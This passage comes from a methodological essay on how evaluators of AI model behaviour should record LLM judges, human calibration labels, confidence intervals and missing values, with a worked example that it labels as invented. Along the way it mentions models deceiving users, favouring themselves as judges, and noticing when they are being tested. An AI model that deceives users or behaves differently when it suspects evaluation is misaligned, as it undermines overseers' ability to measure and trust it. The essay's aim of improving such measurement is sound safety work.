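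Gupta and colleagues repeatedly revised the judge's prompt after seeing where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 went wrong, and acknowledge that this probably helped those two models do best. A model that ranked lower might have done better with a prompt adapted to its own mistakes. However, the team labelled the 40 test transcripts only after finalising the prompt, so they did not tune it to those transcripts.

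An evaluator can correct for selection by scoring the chosen judge once more on fresh transcripts. With 80 labelled transcripts, an evaluator could use 40 to choose a judge and report its agreement on the other 40. If there are too few labels to divide, the record should at least include the number of candidates and all their scores. Ahlqvist and colleagues publish the scores for all the configurations in the table above, but they chose their judge and measured its agreement on the same 65 transcripts. They estimated that averaging two judges changed the correlation by −0.016 compared with Opus 5 alone, with a 95% interval from −0.060 to 0.015. That interval is a fair basis for treating the two options as similar, though Opus 5 would look better from the correlations alone.

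The *Alignment Leaderboard* compared three judges on about 450 transcripts and chose Opus 4.5 partly for its agreement with people. It doesn't report how the other two judges' scores correlated with human scores, so readers can't check whether Opus 4.5 agreed with people most. GPT-5.2's average score of 3.43 was closer than Opus 4.5's to the human average of 3.67.

### What do the error bars cover?

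The error bars on Bloom's charts are standard deviations across three sets of 100 conversations, so they show how much the sets differ from one another. Three results give a poor estimate of how much results vary, so the 95% interval for their average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side. An error bar of 3 points would correspond to an interval of about 7.5 points on either side.

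An advantage of Bloom is that it generates new scenarios for each set, so the error bars include variation from the scenarios as well as random variation in the model's replies. They don't include variation from the choice of judge, because the judge was the same throughout.

The charts in Anthropic's announcement of Petri also have error bars, but the announcement doesn't define them. This matters for the main comparison, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest for misaligned behaviour, ahead of GPT-5 "by a slight margin", with both at about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models faced the same 111 scenarios, so an interval for the paired difference would show whether chance could explain the margin.

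Average scores also don't show how often a behaviour occurs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score for deceiving users, at about 0.07. This could mean that the judge gave 7% of conversations the maximum score and the rest the minimum, or that it scored many of them slightly above the minimum. Anthropic calls the results very provisional and recommends reading transcripts alongside the scores. This is reasonable for a tool designed to find examples of misbehaviour, which are informative whatever the average is, but less reassuring for anyone who uses the averages to rank models.

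The *Alignment Leaderboard* has the most thorough statistics of the five. Each score has a 95% interval and a second interval that allows for correlation within categories of behaviour. The site compares models scenario by scenario and applies the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. If the second interval treats the site's six broad categories as clusters, though, that is very few for a clustered formula.

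The site's target is 32 scenarios per behaviour, with a stated 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. That figure is about right for one paired comparison, but 12 models make 66 pairs, and the stricter threshold needed to correct for them lowers the chance to about 30% for any one behaviour. An evaluator would need roughly 70 scenarios to restore it to 80%. Finding no difference between two models on sycophancy, for example, is therefore weak evidence that they behave alike.

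The site also overstates the evidence that its judge doesn't favour models from its own developer. Claude judges rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, while the outside judges rated them 0.39 points higher. After adjusting for how each judge uses the scale, the site reports a remaining bias of 0.01 points and describes it as statistically negligible, without giving an interval. If half of the 450 transcripts came from Claude models, the interval would extend about 0.2 points on either side. The comparison makes a large bias unlikely, but a bias of 0.1 points would be hard to rule out. The outside judges could also share a preference for Claude models that people don't have.

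Ahlqvist and colleagues state that they calculated 95% confidence intervals using the normal approximation for average scores and Wilson's method for proportions. These intervals do not account for the judge's errors.

Even a quick check can be reported with a confidence interval. METR used a model to edit the agents' written reasoning in MALT, mainly to remove statements that someone had instructed them to misbehave. Its staff looked at 100 runs and found no incorrect edits. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, or about 130 of the 4,426 runs that include reasoning.

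### Which settings would someone need to repeat the result?

Bloom has the most complete record of its settings. Its configuration file, called a seed, contains the behaviour description, any example transcripts, the choice of models and the other options. Gupta and colleagues tell users to always cite a result with its seed, and they publish the seeds for their own experiments.

Their results show why this is necessary. They ranked four Claude models by how often each favoured itself when asked to be a neutral judge, then repeated the test with different settings. They measured the consistency of the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied conversation length, and only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the model running the test could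 do. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every version, but the order of the other three models changed considerably.

The model that plays the user also affects the results. One test compared a model prompted to become more and more cheerful with its ordinary version. The gap between them was about 6 points with most of the models playing the user, but about 1 point with GPT-5 in that role. The judge was the same each time, so recording only the judge's settings would not explain the difference.

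Tools also change between releases. In a later update to Petri, Anthropic revised the tool's simulated scenarios so that models would less often say they were being tested. This revision alone could change a model's score, so the version of the tool belongs in the record along with the version of the judge. Because Petri continues to change, Ahlqvist and colleagues stored a fixed copy of their judge prompts and scenario lists, but they point out that their judge models may still change or disappear.

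They also report how they handled refusals, which most evaluators leave out. If one of their two judges refuses to score a transcript, they use the other judge's score alone. The judges underrate evaluation awareness by 0.15 and 0.72 points on average, so a refusal can slightly change the result. Recording the number of judges for each transcript would show which scores came from only one.

Ahlqvist and colleagues, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, write that developers already average several judges' scores in system cards, the documents that report how they tested a new model. Readers would still need each judge's own score and how closely that judge agrees with people.

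### The four questions, case by case

In the table, "not reported" means that the evaluators describe their method but leave the item out. "Not found" applies only to Petri, whose announcement omits the item but refers readers to a technical report that may contain it.

| | Annotator count | Agreement | Interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloom** (Gupta and colleagues) | 40 transcripts; number of people not reported | Judge with people: 0.86 (Spearman); people with each other: not reported | Standard deviation over three sets; interval for the 0.86 not reported | Full settings published; judge chosen and tested on the same 40 transcripts |
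| **MALT** (METR) | 2,690 runs reviewed; people per run not reported | People with each other: not reported | For the 6% label error: not reported | Each run marked as reviewed or not; calculation of the 6% not reported |
| **Petri** (Anthropic) | Not found | Not found | Error bars shown; definition not found | Tool and sample scenarios published; check of the judge not found |
| **Audit realism** (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | One person, 65 transcripts | Judge with person: 0.80 (Spearman); people with each other: not measurable with one annotator | 95%, formulas stated; interval for the 0.80 not reported | Prompts published; annotator saw the judges' scores; unflagged transcripts unread |
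| **Leaderboard** (*Alignment Leaderboard*) | 50 people; number of responses and people per response not reported | Judge with people: 0.84 (correlation); alpha of 0.73, raters compared not reported | 95% for each score; intervals for agreement not reported | Judge and pass mark stated; selection of the responses people rated not reported |

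## Which fields should a complete record contain?

Much of the information missing from those five publications has no standard field. Existing record formats for AI evaluations have fields for the tested model, the judge's prompt and the software, but few or none for the people who checked the judge.

### Every Eval Ever

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a file format for evaluation results and a public collection of results stored in it. By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results from leaderboards, papers and testing software, originally in 31 formats.

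About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 commented informally. The design included a field if at least one existing tool or publication reported it and most contributors both thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score and expected other evaluators to be able to report it. The last condition made the design less likely to include figures that evaluators rarely collect, such as a judge's sensitivity.

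Version 0.2.0 of the format requires very little about uncertainty:

| Part of the record | Required if present | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number | Everything about its uncertainty |
| Confidence interval | Lower and upper bound | Level, method |
| Standard error | Value | Method |
| Judge block | Judge models, prompt | Rule for combining judges, each judge's temperature and weight, an expert baseline |

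An interval of 10% to 14% is therefore valid even if the record doesn't state its confidence level or which errors it covers. The sample size can be ambiguous too. If an evaluator runs 100 scenarios ten times each, the field for the number of samples could hold 100 or 1,000. The format describes the standard error as the standard deviation divided by the square root of that number, so for the repeated scenarios in the earlier example, entering 1,000 would give 1.0 point instead of the correct 2.0.

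The judge block has one field for human judgement, which holds a single expert or human score to compare with the judge's. Suppose the annotators flagged 10% of transcripts as deceptive and the judge flagged 12%, and an evaluator enters the 10% in this field. The two rates would be just as close if the judge and the annotators had flagged almost entirely different transcripts.

Version 0.2.0 has no dedicated field for the number of human annotators, an agreement coefficient, sensitivity or specificity. Evaluators can add these as free-form details, but they will choose different names, so software can't collect the values reliably.

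The current version, 0.2.2, still has fields for uncertainty and for the judge's model and prompt. Batzner and colleagues describe its top-level fields, none of which is for human annotators. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the format, listed 79 open comments on this version in its July 2026 *Review summary*. None of the ten most-discussed fields concerns uncertainty or the judge.

Evaluators also leave existing fields empty. Batzner and colleagues found the sample count behind the uncertainty in 30% of records, on average across the 31 formats. This average weights a format with a few dozen results the same as one with many thousands, so the share of all results with a sample count could be very different. The field that names the service running the model averaged 27% across formats, but under 2% of all results had it.

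### Evaluation Cards and JudgeArena

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the tests and models, and shows what is missing. To decide what a report should contain, the team reviewed 52 papers, and two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from them. The team also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff (10 people according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text).

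One free-text field covers annotator agreement, the labelling method, quality control and human involvement. It describes the test's data, not the judge. An entry such as "Experts labelled the data with good agreement" would be enough to fill it.

Evaluation Cards flag pairs of results for the same model and test when they differ by more than 5 points. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling error. Suppose two evaluators each read 100 transcripts from a model whose transcripts are labelled positive 12% of the time. Chance alone would put their results more than 5 points apart about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 transcripts each, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. If evaluators filled in the sample counts, the software could adjust the threshold.

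JudgeArena (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) is software for tests in which a judge compares two models' answers. Its record-keeping is based on published lessons about reproducible evaluation. For each run, it automatically saves the exact command, the settings, the software versions and the number of wins, losses, ties and missing results. It also saves hashes of the judge's prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and any edit to the text changes the code, so readers can quickly check whether two runs used the same prompt.

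These details help someone repeat a run, but they don't show whether the judge's labels are right. Lushtaku and colleagues measured that separately by comparing judges with people's votes on a public chatbot comparison site. On English conversations, the best judges had a kappa of only 0.17. When team members relabelled 200 items, their kappa was 0.2, so the task is hard for people too. The run file has no field for either kappa.

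| | Every Eval Ever (0.2.0) | Evaluation Cards | JudgeArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge and prompt** | Optional block | Displays the judge's configuration | Settings and prompt hashes |
| **Number of annotators** | No dedicated field | Free text about the test's data | No field |
| **Agreement** | No dedicated field | Same free-text field | No field |
| **Interval** | Optional; level and method not required | Ignored when comparing results | No field |
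| **Missing information** | Field left out | Shown to the reader | Missing results counted separately |

Fiedler's checklist fills part of this gap by including sensitivity, specificity and J, but it is advice for authors and does not define a file format.

### A record for the running example

The record below is a synthesis, and no published format has exactly these fields. The names, dates and annotators' counts are invented. In the example, a judge reads 1,000 transcripts, one from each of 1,000 unrelated scenarios, and flags 120 of them. Annotators read another 200 transcripts, drawn at random from the same source.

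Each transcript has a short label record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transcript | t-0417, with a hash of its text |
| Scenario | s-0417 |
| Judge record | deception-judge-03 |
| Score and label | 8 out of 10; deceptive |
| Judge calls | 1 requested, 1 valid |
| Human labels | None; not drawn for the calibration set |

The judge record describes the judge and how people checked it:

| Field | Entry |
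|---|---|
| Behaviour and rubric | Deception, rubric version 2.1.0, full text stored |
| Judge model | Provider's name for the exact snapshot; run on 1–3 September 2026 |
| Prompt and settings | Full text and hash; temperature; one behaviour per call |
| Threshold | A score of 7 or higher counts as deceptive |
| Tested model | Model A, exact snapshot |
| Calibration items | 200 transcripts, drawn at random from the same source as the 1,000 |
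| People | Pool of 3; two read every transcript, the third decided 12 disagreements; 412 labels |
| Sight of the judge's labels | None |
| Judges | 1 model, 1 call per transcript |
| Prompts tried | 4, compared on a separate set of transcripts |
| First two annotators, before adjudication | Both flag 16, only the first 5, only the second 7, neither 172 |
| Agreement between them | Cohen's kappa 0.69 (0.53 to 0.86) |
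| Judge against reference label | Both flag 16, only the judge 9, only the reference label 4, neither 171 |
| Agreement between them | Cohen's kappa 0.68 (0.51 to 0.84) |
| Sensitivity | 80% (58% to 92%) |
| Specificity | 95% (91% to 97%) |
| Interval methods | All 95%; large-sample formula for kappa, Wilson for the others |
| Consistency over repeated calls | Not measured |

The aggregate record holds the result:

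| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of conversations in which Model A deceives the user; one behaviour, not an average of several |
| Data | 1,000 transcripts from 1,000 scenarios, one run each; no invalid labels |
| Judge record | deception-judge-03 |
| Naive rate | 12.0% (10.1% to 14.2%) |
| Method | 95%, two-sided, single result; Wilson; unit: scenario |
| Sources covered | Scenarios, runs, judge calls |
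| Corrected rate | 9.7% ± 3.3 points |
| Method | 95%, two-sided, single result; PPI++ with the normal approximation; unit: scenario |
| Sources covered | The same, plus the draw of calibration transcripts |
| Not covered by either interval | Choice of judge and prompt; errors in the reference labels |

Evaluators have run into trouble without some of these entries. One reviewer of Every Eval Ever complained that an average over a whole suite of tests looks the same as the result of a single test, so their software has to infer which is which. The first line of the aggregate record prevents this confusion.

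The transcript hash guards against matching labels to the wrong text. Batzner and colleagues compared published results on a product-matching test with their own rerun. Both sets had 1,000 items with the same position numbers, but no items in common. A different version of a software library had changed the order of the rows before the sample was drawn, so matching by number would have paired unrelated items. They found the mismatch by hashing the items' text. JudgeArena hashes only the index numbers of the selected items, so its hash could miss such a change, although a difference in the software versions it lists would suggest that one was possible.

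### Why the table of counts matters most

If there were room for only one result from the calibration set, it should be the four counts of judge against reference label. The kappa calculated from them leaves out too much, as a comparison with a second judge shows:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Deceptive, not flagged | 4 | 8 |
| Harmless, flagged | 9 | 2 |
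| Harmless, not flagged | 171 | 178 |
| **Kappa** | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80% | 60% |
| **Specificity** | 95% | 99% |

Suppose each judge then flags 12% of the transcripts from another source, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected deception rate of 9.3% for the first judge and 18.5% for the second. A reader who knew only the kappa could not tell which rate applied.

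A reader can also use the counts to calculate the other measures described earlier, including any that the evaluator chose not to report. A reader can add up the counts from two calibration sets, as long as the evaluator chose and labelled the transcripts in both sets the same way.

The four counts still lose some information. They apply to one threshold, so a reader can't work out what the results would have been if a score of 6 had counted as deceptive. If several transcripts come from the same scenario, the counts don't show it, and intervals calculated from them will be too narrow. If the evaluator deliberately included more flagged transcripts, the counts need weights. Storing the judge's score, the human labels, the scenario and the chance of selection for each calibration transcript solves all three problems.

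### Missing values

In the example record, "not measured" means that nobody ran the judge twice on the same transcript. A zero would mean that someone had checked and found no consistency.

Software often confuses a missing score with a score of zero. When Every Eval Ever converts output from the LM Evaluation Harness, a popular testing tool, it gives any item without a numeric score a zero and marks the answer as incorrect. If a converter for behavioural labels did the same, every transcript that the judge failed to score would count as harmless, and the record would not show how many there were.

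Using a number to mean "unknown" is risky too. Version 0.2.0 of Every Eval Ever allows −1 for this purpose when a result is a level such as low, medium or high. If an evaluator also used −1 for unknown individual labels, with 1 for deceptive and 0 for harmless, a program that averaged the labels would report a deception rate of 2%.

JudgeArena records missing results separately from wins, losses and ties. Lushtaku and colleagues show a file from a run of 30 comparisons, in which one model had 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing results. The win rate of 14.3% counts a tie as half a win and leaves out the missing results. Treating the missing results as ties would have raised it to 16.7%. Readers can calculate either figure because the file contains all four counts.

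A plausible default for a missing value can be worse than an obviously wrong one, because the error is harder to notice. If a program replaced a missing sensitivity with zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a corrected rate of −140% in the running example, an obvious error. If it replaced a missing specificity with 100%, the corrected rate would be 15%, which looks reasonable but is far above the 9.3% obtained with the real specificity.

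A blank can also have several meanings, so the record needs words for them:

| Entry | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone measured it and the result was zero | A kappa of zero |
| Not measured | Nobody did the check | No repeated judge calls |
| Not reported | Someone may have done it, but the source doesn't give the result | A leaderboard without a sample size |
| Not applicable | The check makes no sense here | Agreement between people when only one person took part |
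| Undefined | Someone tried, but the calculation has no answer | Kappa when every label is the same |

"Unknown" is too vague to replace these. In the Every Eval Ever collection, 81% of results omit the service that ran the model, and another 18% list it as "unknown". Contributors to the format have not agreed on a rule. An open question in the notes in EvalEval's review is whether "unknown" suits every text and number field or the default should depend on the type of field.

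### One judge record for many labels

The 80% sensitivity describes the judge, so it can be stored once, in a judge record that each of the 1,000 label records references by identifier. Copying it into every label record would suggest that someone had checked each label. If an annotator later found a mistake in the calibration set, the evaluator would also have to update 1,000 copies, and any they missed would contradict the rest.

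Every Eval Ever similarly separates the results for single items from the aggregate results and links them with an identifier. But in version 0.2.0, each aggregate result contains its own judge block, so an evaluator who tests ten models for five behaviours with one judge would enter the judge's details 50 times.

Each combination of behaviour and tested model needs its own judge record, since the judge's error rates may not carry over. An evaluator with ten models and five behaviours may therefore need 50 calibration checks, but can store the judge's name, settings and prompt once for all of them. Lushtaku and colleagues found similar limits for languages. For three of the languages they checked, the interval for their judges' kappa included zero, so they exclude those languages by default.

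References work only if identifiers are unique. In an earlier fault recorded in EvalEval's notes, two different tests, one easy and one hard, received the same file name. If two judge records shared an identifier, a label could be linked to the wrong judge's error rates.

### When a record goes out of date

A judge record describes a particular judge reading particular transcripts under a particular rubric. If any of these changes, the old labels remain a correct account of what the old judge did, but the measured error rates may not apply to new labels. How much work this causes depends on what changed:

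| Change | What the evaluator needs to do |
|---|---|
| New judge model, or an update to the old one | Rerun the judge on the calibration set; existing human labels still work |
| New wording of the prompt, same definition of the behaviour | The same |
| New threshold for the judge's score | Recalculate from the stored scores |
| New definition of the behaviour | Have people relabel the calibration set, then rerun the judge |
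| New tested model, or a new kind of task | Collect human labels on its transcripts |
| Mistake found in a reference label | Recalculate and publish a corrected record |
| New version of the file format | Nothing, if the old record remains readable |

Only two of these changes require new human labels, which are the expensive part. Replacing the judge costs little if the evaluator has kept the calibration transcripts.

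Version numbers can show what kind of change a new version contains. *The portable JSON Schemas*, which documents an evaluation tool for the website software Drupal, includes an example rubric file with the version number 1.0.0. By a common software convention, the first number goes up when a new version is incompatible with the old one. For a rubric, that would be any edit that could move a transcript to another category. Correcting a spelling mistake would change only the last number, though it would still change the prompt's hash.

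A changed hash means that the evaluator should check the judge again, though its results may not have changed. Lushtaku and colleagues translated their judge's prompt into four languages to match the conversations it was reading, and compared the win rates of eight models before and after. None of the 32 win rates moved by more than about 2 points. But some prompt changes described earlier had much larger effects, so an evaluator can't assume in advance that the effect will be small.

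An evaluator can catch a provider's unannounced update to a judge only by rerunning the judge regularly on the same labelled transcripts. Once the provider withdraws the judge, the evaluator can no longer do this. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that GPT-4o, a judge used in several well-known tests, is being retired.

Evaluators should correct a record by adding a new one rather than overwriting it, because someone may already have published an analysis based on the original. Batzner and colleagues propose this rule for Every Eval Ever. A corrected record links to the one it replaces, and a withdrawn record stays in the collection with a note giving the reason. They had not yet needed the procedure for a dispute when they wrote the paper.

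### Should any of these fields be compulsory?

The most obvious objection is the time that human labelling takes. In the example, people supplied 412 labels, which at ten minutes per transcript is almost 70 hours of work for one behaviour and one tested model. Reuel and colleagues add that evaluators have generally not adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand.

Most of this work is measuring, not recording. Software already has the judge's name, prompt, settings, date and number of valid replies, and JudgeArena shows that it can save such details without extra work by the evaluator. An evaluator who can't afford human labels can enter "not measured" in a few seconds.

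Many records also lack details that would be easy to report. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure, and found that 94% were missing the temperature setting, although whoever ran the test must have been able to look it up. They also compared 180 pairs of model and test that both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported. On average, the outside evaluators' records contained 17% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none. Some of these settings may appear in papers that the automatic collection didn't read closely enough, but the pattern suggests that evaluators leave out details even when reporting them would take almost no effort.

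A second objection is that more fields will create false precision. An evaluator who must supply an interval may enter whatever a standard function returns, such as the ±2 points that assumes independent transcripts, when the interval should be ±4 because scenarios are repeated. The record would then look complete but be misleading. Evaluation Cards give each test a score for how many fields are filled in, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this score doesn't measure the quality of the entries.

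I think this objection is right that intervals shouldn't be compulsory, but it supports requiring anyone who gives an interval to state the method. Every Eval Ever already has conditional rules like this. In version 0.2.0, a score on a continuous scale must come with the lowest and highest possible values, and a score in levels must come with the levels' names. A similar rule could require every interval to come with its confidence level, formula, resampling unit and the sources of uncertainty it covers. Evaluators without an interval would not have to invent one. The rule can't prevent someone from using the wrong formula, but readers would be able to notice the mistake.

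The third objection is that strict requirements would exclude older results. Of the 50,461 combinations that Reuel and colleagues examined, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings they consider the minimum for repeating a test, so requiring just those settings would have left 1,763. Requirements for human labels would probably exclude far more, and often nobody could supply the missing details now.

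Both projects therefore accept partial records. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, from two testing tools that ran it differently. If someone submitted a third score without naming the tool, the software would issue a warning, mark the field as absent and accept the score. Anyone who needed to know the tool could filter that score out, while others could still use it.

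Accepting partial records is the right policy for an archive. A partial record is more useful than none, especially if it includes the transcripts, because someone can add human labels later. The drawback is that an evaluator who measured a kappa of 0.3 can leave it out, and the blank will look the same as one left by someone who never measured it. Displaying omissions, as Evaluation Cards do, puts some pressure on evaluators to explain them. Requiring an explicit "not measured" puts more pressure on them, because an evaluator who did measure the kappa would have to make a false statement to hide it.

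The rules can reasonably be stricter for new results than for old ones, because the evaluator can still collect the information. For a new behavioural rate, I would require the judge's exact name and prompt, the number of transcripts and scenarios, the number of invalid labels, and either the table of counts with an explanation of how its items were chosen or the words "not measured". The evaluator already has all of this except the table. Results from before the rule could go in the same archive, with "not reported" in any missing fields.
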